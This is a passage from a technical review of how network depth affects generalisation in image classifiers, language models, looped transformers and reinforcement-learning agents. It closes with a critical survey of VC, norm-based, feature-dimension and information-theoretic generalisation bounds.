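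To make this feasible, Pakman and colleagues restricted every weight to +1 or −1. They used 30, 300 or 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and compared a basic network with a deeper one and a wider one. For each network, they measured the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling, using both ordinary and stochastic gradient descent. The advantage ranged from 16.7 to 30.2 percentage points with 30 images, and from 5.4 to 13.5 with 600.

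The advantage was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all 12 combinations of network, dataset and training method, although in four of them it grew slightly between 300 and 600. The overall decline helps reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the training data often do as well as carefully trained ones.

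The same experiment provides a rare comparison of networks with different depths but nearly equal size. The basic network has depth three and 75,958 weights. The deeper one has a second convolutional layer, for a depth of four and 76,282 weights. Each cell below gives test accuracy at depth three, then at depth four.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
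|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% → 29.5% | 58.7% → 55.2% | 55.9% → 46.2% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% → 70.5% | 83.2% → 78.8% | 78.3% → 77.0% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% → 72.9% | 88.5% → 85.5% | 81.7% → 80.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% → 32.4% | 58.8% → 53.6% | 56.3% → 49.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% → 61.5% | 76.5% → 72.8% | 69.4% → 67.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% → 65.6% | 76.4% → 71.0% | 75.7% → 72.4% |

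The extra layer lowered the average accuracy of the trained networks in all 12 comparisons. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but it would be surprising for all 12 to be in the same direction by chance. With random sampling, the extra layer raised accuracy in three cases and lowered it in three.

This conflicts with Peleg and Hein's conclusion that the harm comes from the architecture. If they were right, the random networks should have suffered too, especially with 30 images, where the conditions were closest to Peleg and Hein's, but they improved slightly while the trained networks lost 3.5 to 9.7 points. Pakman and colleagues think the discrepancy probably comes from the particular networks and datasets. Two-valued weights may also matter, because they need a special training method and behave differently from ordinary weights.

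### What tiny samples can show about depth

Experiments with a few dozen images can show that extra depth sometimes hurts networks that fit their training data perfectly. They are not reliable evidence of whether the architecture or gradient descent is responsible in larger experiments, because the difference between random and trained networks changes with the amount of data.

Although the difference shrinks, the harm from depth doesn't necessarily disappear. Averaged over both datasets and both training methods, the trained networks in Pakman and colleagues' experiment did 6.2 points worse with the extra layer when there were 30 training images, 2.8 points worse with 300 and 3.4 points worse with 600. Six hundred images is also a very small training set, and in Nichani and colleagues' experiments, test loss rose with depth even with 25,000.

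The ranking at small sample sizes also does not always persist at larger ones. On Mori and Ueda's 3-local task, a network of depth eight and width 100 failed to learn the rule from fewer than about 15,000 examples. With enough examples, it generalised better than a network of depth two with nearly three times as many parameters.

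## Depth in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, the same as guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

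Most of the models below are transformers. A transformer layer consists of two residual blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, which processes each token separately. Depth here means the number of transformer layers, as in the sources, so the number of successive layers of trainable weights is several times larger. Width is how many numbers represent each token between layers. A transformer of depth L and width W usually has about 12LW² parameters, plus those in the embedding tables, which convert tokens to numbers and back.

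### Loss when a model sees each text once

Language models often go through their training set only once, whereas image classifiers go through theirs many times. Each batch of text is then new to the model, so the loss on that batch, measured before the weights change, is a test loss. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) relies on this when it treats training loss as a stand-in for validation loss. The match is not perfect, because web text contains duplicates. The *Index SLM Technical Report* found one list of month names, from a drop-down menu, 156,000 times in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. With well-cleaned text, though, the generalisation gap should be small at any depth.

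If the gap is close to zero for every network, depth cannot lower the test loss by narrowing the gap. A lower loss then mostly means a better fit, as with network A in the invented example. The deeper model may also reach a given loss after fewer tokens, but every new example is a new training step, so this saving could come from faster optimisation. To learn whether depth improves generalisation in any other sense, researchers have to test models on something other than more of the same text, such as a different task or new combinations of familiar parts.

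Early results on depth differed between loss and transfer. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss depended mainly on the number of parameters and only weakly on a model's shape, within reasonable limits. Tay and colleagues reported that deeper models transferred better, which suggests that shape matters more for transfer. However, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* that Tay and colleagues did not control for size.

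### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

The 36-layer Index model described earlier was consistently better than the 9-layer one, although both have 1.01 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. The developers measured the average score on six benchmarks, not loss, and did not establish at what depth the benefit ends.

Fahim and Karim trained 30 transformers and concluded that many language models are too deep. Their larger models included these:

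| Depth | Width | Width ÷ depth | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 1.21 billion | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 1.11 billion | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 1.08 billion | 2.839 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 1.11 billion | 2.978 |
| 16 | 3,840 | 240 | 3.23 billion | 2.553 |
| 40 | 2,432 | 61 | 3.09 billion | 2.519 |
| 72 | 1,792 | 25 | 2.96 billion | 2.681 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 6.86 billion | 2.298 |
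| 64 | 2,816 | 44 | 6.38 billion | 2.417 |

These results are compatible with the Index comparison. Near one billion parameters, Fahim and Karim's models had the lowest loss at 24 layers and nearly as low a loss at 48. The 36-layer Index model is between those depths, and the 9-layer one is shallower than any model of that size in the table. Both experiments are consistent with models performing worse when they have too few or too many layers.

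Fahim and Karim trained only two model shapes near seven billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that 32 layers is the best depth. The 64-layer model had 7% fewer parameters and used 10% less training compute, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.119 nats in loss. In their smaller experiments, doubling a 16-layer model from 305 million to 609 million parameters lowered the loss by only 0.079 nats.

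The paper's parameter counts are inconsistent. It gives the 64-layer model 6.38 billion parameters in some places and 7.08 billion in others. The first figure makes the model smaller than the one it was compared with, and the second makes it larger. The layer sizes agree with 6.38 billion. The paper also lists a 56-layer model of width 2,176 at 3.03 billion parameters, although its layer sizes imply 3.40 billion.

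Each model was trained once, with the same random seed. Fahim and Karim argue that this makes the differences "purely a function" of shape, but networks of different shapes get different starting weights from the same seed. Their standard errors, about 0.01 or less, come from fluctuations late in a single run and don't measure variation between runs. A difference of 0.119 is probably too large to be chance, but some of their other evidence is weaker. At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. They attribute the partial recovery at 32 layers to the added parameters, but variation between runs could also explain it.

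Their general rules are even less well supported. According to one formula, adding layers does harm beyond a critical depth of 2.43 ln W, where W is the width. For a width of 2,432 this is about 19 layers, yet the best of their three-billion-parameter models had that width and 40 layers. They also derive a rule that width should grow much faster than depth as compute increases. The derivation assumes that loss depends on depth and width only through the parameter count. Under that assumption, every split of the same number of parameters between depth and width gives the same loss, so the loss cannot determine which split is best.

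The most important weakness may be that all 30 models used the same peak learning rate, or step size, of 0.0003, whatever their depth.

### How untuned settings penalise depth

Researchers usually tune the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights on small models, then carry them over to large ones. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied how to do this when depth changes. They considered residual networks with L blocks in which each block updates the running total h as

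new h = h + L^(−α) g(h)

An ordinary residual network has α = 0. At the start of training, the blocks' outputs are roughly independent, so their sum grows in proportion to √L. But a training step can shift all the blocks' outputs in the same direction, and these changes add up in proportion to L. A learning rate that works for two layers may therefore be far too high for a hundred.

Setting α to at least ½ keeps the starting values stable, but Dey and colleagues argue that α = 1 has a further advantage. Suppose a block multiplies h by two weights, u and v, and adds L^(−α)uvh to the total. If training changes the weights by Δu and Δv, the block's contribution changes by

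L^(−α)h(vΔu + uΔv + ΔuΔv)

For all L blocks together to change the output by a fixed amount, each has to contribute about 1/L of that change. This requires Δu and Δv to be of order L^(α−1), which makes the last term about L^(α−1) times the size of the other two. With 100 blocks and α = ½, this ratio is about a tenth, and it tends to zero as depth grows. Each block then responds almost linearly to changes in its weights, which wastes part of what a nonlinear block can learn. With α = 1, the ratio does not shrink as depth grows.

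CompleteP is Dey and colleagues' name for the version with α = 1 and matching adjustments to learning rates and other settings. In tests on models of 2 to 128 layers, it was the only method whose best learning rate stayed the same as depth changed. They then trained models of different widths and depths, each with about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, using settings tuned at two layers. The comparison below includes µP, a widely used method that adjusts settings for width but not for depth.

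| Method | Loss with 32 layers, width 1,984 | Loss with 179 layers, width 832 | Penalty for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| µP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| α = ½ | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

Nearly half of the deep model's apparent disadvantage under µP came from poorly adjusted settings. The pattern also held with ten times as much data per parameter. For models with 300 million parameters, going from 24 to 125 layers raised the loss by 0.086 under µP and by 0.054 under CompleteP.

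CompleteP reduces the penalty for extreme depth compared with µP, but the best width-to-depth ratio is the same under both. At 1.5 billion parameters, this ratio was about 60, and it rose with model size. The loss stayed within 1% of the best at ratios as low as 11.8 with CompleteP and 38.7 with µP. The ratio of about 100 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended came from experiments that used neither µP nor CompleteP.

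This makes Fahim and Karim's penalties look too large to be due to depth alone. Their 80-layer model had a ratio of 13 and a loss 5.6% above that of their best model of the same size. Their 64-layer model had a ratio of 44 and a loss 5.2% higher than the 32-layer model's, whereas Dey and colleagues found a penalty below 1% at that ratio even under µP. Both groups used the same text collection and tokenizer, though their models and token budgets differed. The best ratio may also be higher at seven billion parameters, which Dey and colleagues did not test. The comparison gives little reason to think that 64 layers are inherently too many until someone repeats it with settings tuned for each depth.

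### Why loss may fall in inverse proportion to depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to measure the separate contributions of depth and width. The usual scaling law combines them in a single term for the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues split that term in two:

loss = a/W^p + b/L^q + c/D^s + e

Here D is the number of training tokens, e is the loss that no model can remove, and a, b and c are constants. They fitted this formula to 203 training runs from the Chinchilla project, a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the depth halves the depth term.

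The fit is close, with an average error of 0.4%, but the depth exponent is the least certain of the three. Liu and colleagues left out the 40 runs with the highest losses, which did not follow the same pattern. Depth and width also mostly increased together in the Chinchilla models, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 203 runs, the average depth exponent was 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02, far smaller than the error of 0.3 from the original fit. It is unclear which figure better reflects the uncertainty.

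If the width and depth exponents are both 1, increasing width and depth in proportion gives the lowest loss for a given number of parameters. This conflicts somewhat with Dey and colleagues' finding that the best ratio of width to depth rises with model size.

Liu and colleagues then asked what the layers do, and considered three possibilities:

- Under composition, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before.
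- Under smooth refinement, the layers take small steps along a continuous path, and more layers follow the path more accurately.
- Under averaging, many layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel.

To tell these apart, they measured the angle by which each layer turns the list of numbers representing a token. In Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 layers, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers each turned it by a smaller angle that varied little between them. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the exceptions seem to have been the first tokens of documents, which the middle layers barely changed. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the list by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. This is evidence against composition, under which a deeper model would keep the same early steps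 and add new ones. Successive changes also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path.

Averaging also predicts the right exponent. If L layers make independent errors, the error of their average is proportional to 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/L. For a well-trained network that follows a smooth path, the same kind of argument predicts 1/L³.

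Liu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When the layers of the 128-layer network had unrelated weights, the depth exponent was about 1. When they all shared the same weights, which produces a smooth path, the exponent started close to 1 and rose to 3 with enough training. It stayed low for longer when the targets put most of their probability on a few outcomes. Language models also have to learn sharply peaked predictions, and developers often stop training them before the loss has levelled off, so an exponent near 1 does not rule out smooth refinement.

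The measurements also don't rule out composition in a few stages. Liu and colleagues traced how a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and found two groups of layers with different roles. They suggest that layers may average within each group while the groups build on one another. The angles don't show what information a layer adds, since a small change might contain an essential step. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, a few predictions that need many steps would hardly affect it.

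Other evidence also suggests that many layers do similar work. Petty and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gromov and colleagues that nearly half of the layers of deep language models can be removed after training without much harm to performance on other tasks.

### New combinations of familiar words

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts seen in training. In COGS, one of the tests that Petty and colleagues used, a model translates English sentences into a formal notation. Some test sentences use a known word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Others have new structures, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

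Petty and colleagues trained three families of transformers, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they made the feed-forward networks narrower as they added layers, to keep the number of parameters fixed. They trained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then on examples of the test task.

On ordinary text, adding the first few layers reduced perplexity the most. In the smallest family, a one-layer model had 1.59 times the perplexity of the best model, and in the largest family it had 1.99 times. The best depths were 5, 12 and 24 layers, from the smallest family to the largest. Beyond these depths, perplexity rose as the feed-forward networks became very narrow.

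Deeper models generally did better on the compositional tests too, but accuracy often levelled off after a few layers. This happened at 4 to 6 layers on COGS, and at 2 to 4 layers on a simplified version of COGS and a set of geography questions, whatever the size of the model. On COGS, nearly all of the gain came on sentences that used known words in new roles. Even the deepest models in the largest family systematically failed on new sentence structures.

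Deeper models also had lower perplexity, which might by itself explain their better test results. To check, Petty and colleagues took deeper models from earlier in training, when their perplexity equalled the final perplexity of a shallower model, and trained these on COGS. The deeper models still generalised better, up to six layers. They also did better at equal loss on ordinary examples of the task. These comparisons are the best evidence here that depth can affect more than how well a language model fits its training text, but they used a single run per model. The way parameters were divided could instead explain the advantage, because each added layer brought a full-sized attention block, leaving the deeper models with more of their parameters in attention and fewer in feed-forward networks.

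### Depth without new parameters

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times. Twelve layers applied twice have the same depth as a 24-layer model and require the same computation, but have half the layer parameters. Researchers can therefore increase depth without adding parameters or narrowing the layers.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) began with artificial tasks in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a model with a single layer never gave the right answer. Applying the same layer 12 times gave the right answer 99.6% of the time, almost as often as using 12 separate layers. They then trained language models of up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The last three columns of the table below give average scores. The "simple reasoning" tasks include following chains of assignments such as a = 1, c = a.

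| Layers | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, applied twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, applied six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, did better on every measure than models that applied the same number of layers once. They did worse than a model with 24 separate layers on perplexity and factual recall, but better on simple reasoning. The model that applied twelve layers twice also did better on maths problems. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that memory depends mainly on parameters and reasoning more on depth.

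They also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed separate groups of four layers towards the same weights. Its perplexity was 7.38, about the same as the ordinary model's, but its maths score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and its simple reasoning score from 47.5 to 57.2. Since size, depth and perplexity barely differed, the gain must have come from the function that training selected. However, the scores are noisy, and a weaker version of the penalty lowered the simple reasoning score to 42.5.

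Later experiments confirm that looped models need fewer parameters than models with separate layers but have a higher loss. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models for *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, in which each token passed through 20 layers, counting repeats. Four layers were always separate, and the other 16 passes came from a block applied once, twice, four or eight times. In their fitted law, a block with N parameters applied r times is equivalent to r^0.46 × N parameters in separate layers, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53 for the exponent. A block applied four times is therefore equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks but requires as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

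The exponent rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues added a second parallel residual path between loops, and fell to 0.38 when they calculated gradients only for the later loops to save compute.

They did not reproduce the advantage in reasoning. On maths problems and simple reasoning, differences between looped and ordinary models were no larger than the variation between runs. Their largest models were about the same size as those of Saunshi and colleagues but were trained on 47 billion tokens instead of 250 billion. They suggest that training on text with more reasoning in it might make a difference measurable.

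Other comparisons at equal depth or compute also gave mixed results. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary models outscored looped models of the same depth on benchmarks. The gap shrank with model size and grew with the number of loops. In *CHASE* (2026), ordinary 24-layer models had the best perplexity, but looped models were competitive on other tasks and sometimes did better.

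In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, applied four times, beat an ordinary model of the same size on all 12 benchmarks, including by 14 points on grade-school maths and 22 on a reading test that requires calculation. But an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters, which needs as much computation as three loops, matched or beat the looped model on every benchmark. Most of the larger model's lead was in knowledge and common sense. These results favour separate parameters for a given amount of computation, though looping is attractive when memory is limited.

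The most direct evidence of generalisation comes from tests on problems longer than those in training. *SanSi* (2026) trained a looped model on puzzles that need up to 8 dependent steps and tested it on puzzles that need up to 16. On one kind of puzzle, about chains of liars, the model was at least 75% accurate up to 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with about three times as many parameters, reached only 3 steps after the same training, and remained at chance on unseen lengths even after four times as much training.

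The two models differ in more than looping, so the comparison with Qwen doesn't isolate depth. Comparing different numbers of loops in one model holds the weights fixed, but it may exaggerate the benefit of depth, because a model that learns to use several loops may do badly when stopped after one. In *Closing the Loop*, for instance, the looped model stopped after a single pass did worse than the ordinary model of equal size on every benchmark. Still, success on 11-step puzzles after training on puzzles of no more than 8 steps is a form of generalisation that a better fit to the training examples does not guarantee.

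### Agents with 1,000 layers

Depth has also helped in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and networks usually have only a few layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang et al., 2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals without rewards or demonstrations, using residual networks with up to 1,024 layers. Depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. Because an agent gathers its own training data, these gains may partly reflect better data rather than better generalisation. One experiment tested generalisation more directly by training agents in a maze only on goals close to the starting point and testing them on more distant ones. Success improved as depth increased from 4 to 16 to 64 layers.

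## How generalisation bounds depend on depth

A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the generalisation gap. The limit typically holds with probability at least 1 − δ and depends on the number of training examples n, the confidence 1 − δ, and the complexity of a set of functions. Zhao describes these three as a trade-off. Bounds differ mainly in how they measure complexity, and depth affects a bound through that measure.

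Complexity matters because training uses the same examples to choose a network and to estimate its error. For a network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with at least 95% probability that the error on 50,000 random images is within 0.61 percentage points of the true error. But training picks a network because it does well on those images, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The usual solution is to prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every function training might return. The more varied these functions are, the looser the bound has to be.

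A bound can grow with depth even if the generalisation gap does not. If the bound is 10% for a 20-layer network and 40% for a 100-layer one, the deeper network may still have the smaller gap. The bound might grow only because of a weakness in the proof. Researchers call a bound on an error rate vacuous if it exceeds 100%.

### Counting labellings

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of binary classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. The class shatters a set if, for every way of splitting the points into two groups, some classifier in the class produces that split. Straight lines in the plane, for example, shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is three.

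Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with P parameters and L layers of weights is of order PL log P, unless L is nearly as large as P. Doubling the depth at a fixed number of parameters therefore roughly doubles the largest VC dimension. For networks of threshold units, it is of order P log P regardless of depth.

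In the proof, the network stores many labels in the binary digits of a single weight, and the extra layers read off the digits one after another. In one version, a network with 103 layers and 1,642 parameters can produce any labelling of a particular set of 20,000 points, because 1,000 of its weights hold 20 labels each.

With n training examples, the VC bound on the generalisation gap is of order √(VC dimension/n). For Li and Xu's residual networks on CIFAR-10, the VC dimension estimate PL log P is 67 million at 20 layers and 2.7 billion at 110. Dividing by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives 37 and 233, so the bound increases with depth, whereas the measured gap fell from 7.52 to 5.76 percentage points. The VC dimension may still correctly describe what deeper networks could do in the worst case.

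### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Small weights limit how much a function can vary, however many weights there are. For a linear predictor whose weight vector has norm at most M, on inputs of norm at most B, the bound on the generalisation gap is of order MB/√n for n training examples, whatever the input dimension. Researchers have looked for similar bounds for deep networks.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much a network can magnify a change in its input. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 1,024 at 10 layers and 1,048,576 at 20. A generalisation bound of the form product/√n, where n is the number of training examples, then falls below 1 only when n exceeds a million at 10 layers and a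 trillion at 20. If every layer had a spectral norm of 1, the product would be 1 at every depth.

The product is a worst case, which a network reaches only if each layer's most stretched output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most. In Li and Xu's experiments with ten-layer fully connected networks on MNIST, an established bound based on spectral norms ranged from 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶, while the actual generalisation gaps were about two percentage points.

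Many proofs of such bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well, on average, the best function in a class matches random labels. In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues bounded it by peeling off one layer at a time. Removing the nonlinearity at each step multiplied the bound by 2, so the final bound contained 2ᴸ as well as a product of norms. They used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never smaller than the spectral norm.

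Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to avoid the exponential factor. They peel off the layers inside an exponential function and take the logarithm at the end, so the factors of 2 contribute L ln 2 instead of 2ᴸ. Tuning a free parameter reduces this to a square root:

complexity ≤ B(√(2L ln 2) + 1) × M₁M₂…M_L / √n

Here M₁ to M_L are limits on the layers' Frobenius norms. At 20 layers, the factor in brackets is 6.3, compared with 1,048,576 in the older bound. In *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, Sellke (2023) showed that even the square root usually disappears. It remains only if nearly all of the early layers are approximately rank one, meaning that each sends its inputs close to a single line.

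The bound still contains the product of the layers' norms, however. Golowich and colleagues point out that this product grows like 2ᴸ even when each layer's Frobenius norm is only 2. A layer that copies 100 numbers unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, so the product for ten such layers is ten billion, even though their output equals their input. Golowich and colleagues also prove that, for classes of networks defined by limits on each layer's norm, bounds generally have to depend on products of norms.

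"Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks" gives a bound that does not depend on depth. It requires the product of the layers' Frobenius norms to stay below a constant and the product of their spectral norms to stay above another. With n training examples, the bound falls only as n to the power −¼ instead of −½. In a very deep network, these conditions force most layers to be close to rank one. A shallow network followed by a function of a single number can then approximate the whole network, which is largely why the bound does not depend on depth.

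Norm-based bounds for convolutional networks are large partly because a convolutional layer, written out as a full matrix, repeats its filter at every position in the image, which inflates the Frobenius norm. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*, count each filter once. For a ten-layer network that takes 1,024 pixels as input and whose units each combine two neighbours without overlap, their method improves the bound by a factor of about six million, provided no pixel is much brighter than average. But the bound still contains the product of the filters' norms, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) still describes exponential dependence on depth as typical of bounds for whole classes of networks.

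### Networks that can fit anything

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) revealed a problem that tighter proofs cannot fix. The researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly. Their test error was 90%, no better than guessing, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook.

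The gap was therefore 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has to cover this case, so it cannot be much below 90 points. The same bound applies to the same architecture trained on the true labels, where the gap is far smaller. The bound may be correct, but it can't explain why the network generalises. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose with the share of random labels, although the architecture and the number of examples never changed.

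Such bounds are equally unhelpful for comparing depths. If a 20-layer network and a 100-layer one can both fit random labels, the limit is close to 90 points or higher for both, regardless of which generalises better on real labels. A useful bound must depend on the data, the trained weights or the training method.

*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on test error that depends on how far the test examples lie from the nearest training examples, and not on depth or width. It considers networks with no more training examples than input dimensions, which means at most 784 images for MNIST. If the training inputs are linearly independent and no layer is wider than the one before, the paper can construct weights that give zero training loss. But the first layer of this construction does all of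 the fitting and the later ones just pass its output along, which is why extra depth does no harm.

### Counting the directions that features use

Li and Xu's bound uses the trained weights and the data together. Without constants and logarithmic factors, and under conditions explained below, it is

gap ≤ √(S/n), where S is the sum over layers of (d_in + d_out) × k

Here d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer, and k is the effective dimension of its input features, the values the layer receives when the network processes the training examples. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which these features extend noticeably, at a chosen precision ε.

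Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights. The layer adds two million to S if its input features use all 1,000 directions, but only 20,000 if they use ten.

Each setting of the weights has its own bound, so a network trained on real labels can have a lower bound than the same network trained on random labels. Products of norms also matter much less. They affect which directions count as noticeable, but if the features have few strong directions, the bound depends on these products only logarithmically.

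Every layer adds a term to the formula that is zero or positive, so a deeper network can have a lower bound only if its features use fewer directions. Li and Xu investigated whether they do, using residual networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives PL log P and what they call the Riemannian dimension, the full version of S with its logarithmic factors. The last column is the square root of the Riemannian dimension divided by 50,000.

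| Layers | Gap (points) | PL log P | Riemannian dimension | Resulting limit, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.52 | 67 million | 8.8 million | 13.3 |
| 32 | 6.95 | 193 million | 10.0 million | 14.1 |
| 44 | 6.27 | 387 million | 6.3 million | 11.3 |
| 56 | 6.37 | 651 million | 5.2 million | 10.2 |
| 74 | 6.15 | 1,179 million | 3.2 million | 8.0 |
| 110 | 5.76 | 2,723 million | 2.6 million | 7.2 |

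The bounds are all vacuous, since even the lowest, 7.2, means 720%. The Riemannian dimension ranks the networks much better than PL log P does, though. The network with the lower Riemannian dimension also has the smaller gap in 13 of the 15 pairs, compared with one pair in 15 for PL log P. The two exceptions are from 20 to 32 layers, where the dimension rose but the gap fell, and from 44 to 56 layers, where the dimension fell but the gap rose slightly.

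Li and Xu's layer-by-layer figures make their conclusion that larger networks compress their features more less convincing. The number of directions counted in the input is 384 at 20 and 32 layers, 17 at 44 layers, and zero in the three deeper networks, even though every network receives the same photographs. Feature learning cannot compress the photographs themselves, so the threshold for counting a direction must have changed. That threshold depends on the weights and on ε, which Li and Xu chose separately for each network to minimise the bound. Some of the decline in deeper layers may have the same cause.

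The count of 384 is also the highest the method allowed. To save memory, Li and Xu compressed each layer's features to at most an eighth of their original number before measuring them, and 384 is an eighth of the 3,072 numbers in an image. Several other layers in the shallower networks reach the one-eighth limit too, so their true counts may be higher. The reported totals also look too small. One layer of the 20-layer network has 16,384 input features and a count of 2,048, which by the full formula should add at least 23 million to the total, but the reported total is only 8.8 million.

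Even with perfect measurements, these figures would give a guaranteed bound only under a further condition. Li and Xu's unconditional theorem uses the features of the whole population of possible examples, which nobody can observe. To replace them with the features of the training examples, they assume two things about every layer:

- Along the directions that count as noticeable in the training data, the population's features are at most a constant factor stronger.
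- In all other directions, the population's features stay close to or below the threshold.

These have to hold for every permitted setting of the weights and at every precision, not just for the trained network. A network might produce simple features on its training images and more varied ones on new images, which would make the bound too optimistic. Li and Xu leave open how to verify the condition. They also used products of spectral norms to estimate how strongly later layers magnify changes, but these estimates may not hold throughout the range of weights that the theorem requires. The theory covers fully connected networks, so they treated the residual networks as fully connected.

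### Losing information from layer to layer

A network that has memorised its training examples must have stored information about them in its weights. Information-theoretic bounds measure this as the mutual information between the weights and each example, which is zero if the two are independent. The generalisation gap is at most a constant times the average, over the training examples, of the square root of this information.

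*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) extends this idea to the layers of a network. Processing data cannot add information, so a bound calculated from one layer's output is never larger than the bound from the layer before. The theorem compares layers within one network, not networks of different depths, although the paper presents it as evidence for the benefits of depth. If every layer is one-to-one, no information is lost and the bounds are all equal. In the paper's worked example, where a linear network separates two clusters of points, the tightest bound does not change with depth.

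For the reduction to build up from layer to layer, the layers have to be random. One way to achieve this is dropout, which sets each unit to zero with some probability p during training. A layer of width w then multiplies the relevant information about the input by at most

1 − pʷ

where pʷ is the probability that every unit in the layer is dropped at once. With p = ½ and two units per layer, the factor is ¾, and ten layers reduce the limit on the information to about 6% of its original value. With 100 units per layer, pʷ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so even a million layers would make no measurable difference. The information about the labels doesn't shrink in either case, because the labels do not pass through the layers.

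A deeper network may also have more weights in which to store information. In a small numerical example, He, Yu and Goldfeld added a hidden layer to a network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units. The bound fell only if the new layer was narrow enough, and it was lowest when the layer had a single unit, so that all the network's information about the input would have to pass through one number. They attribute this result to their worst-case estimate of the information.

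They get a firmer result for the Gibbs algorithm, an idealised training method that draws weights at random and favours those with low training loss. A parameter α sets how strongly it favours them. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

(α/4n) × √(γη + 1 − γ)

Here η is the product of the layers' factors, such as 1 − pʷ for dropout, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that reflects how the information divides between inputs and labels. With α and γ fixed, adding noisy layers lowers this limit, but not below (α/4n)√(1 − γ). The limit also rises in proportion to α, which has to be large for the algorithm to fit the training data closely.

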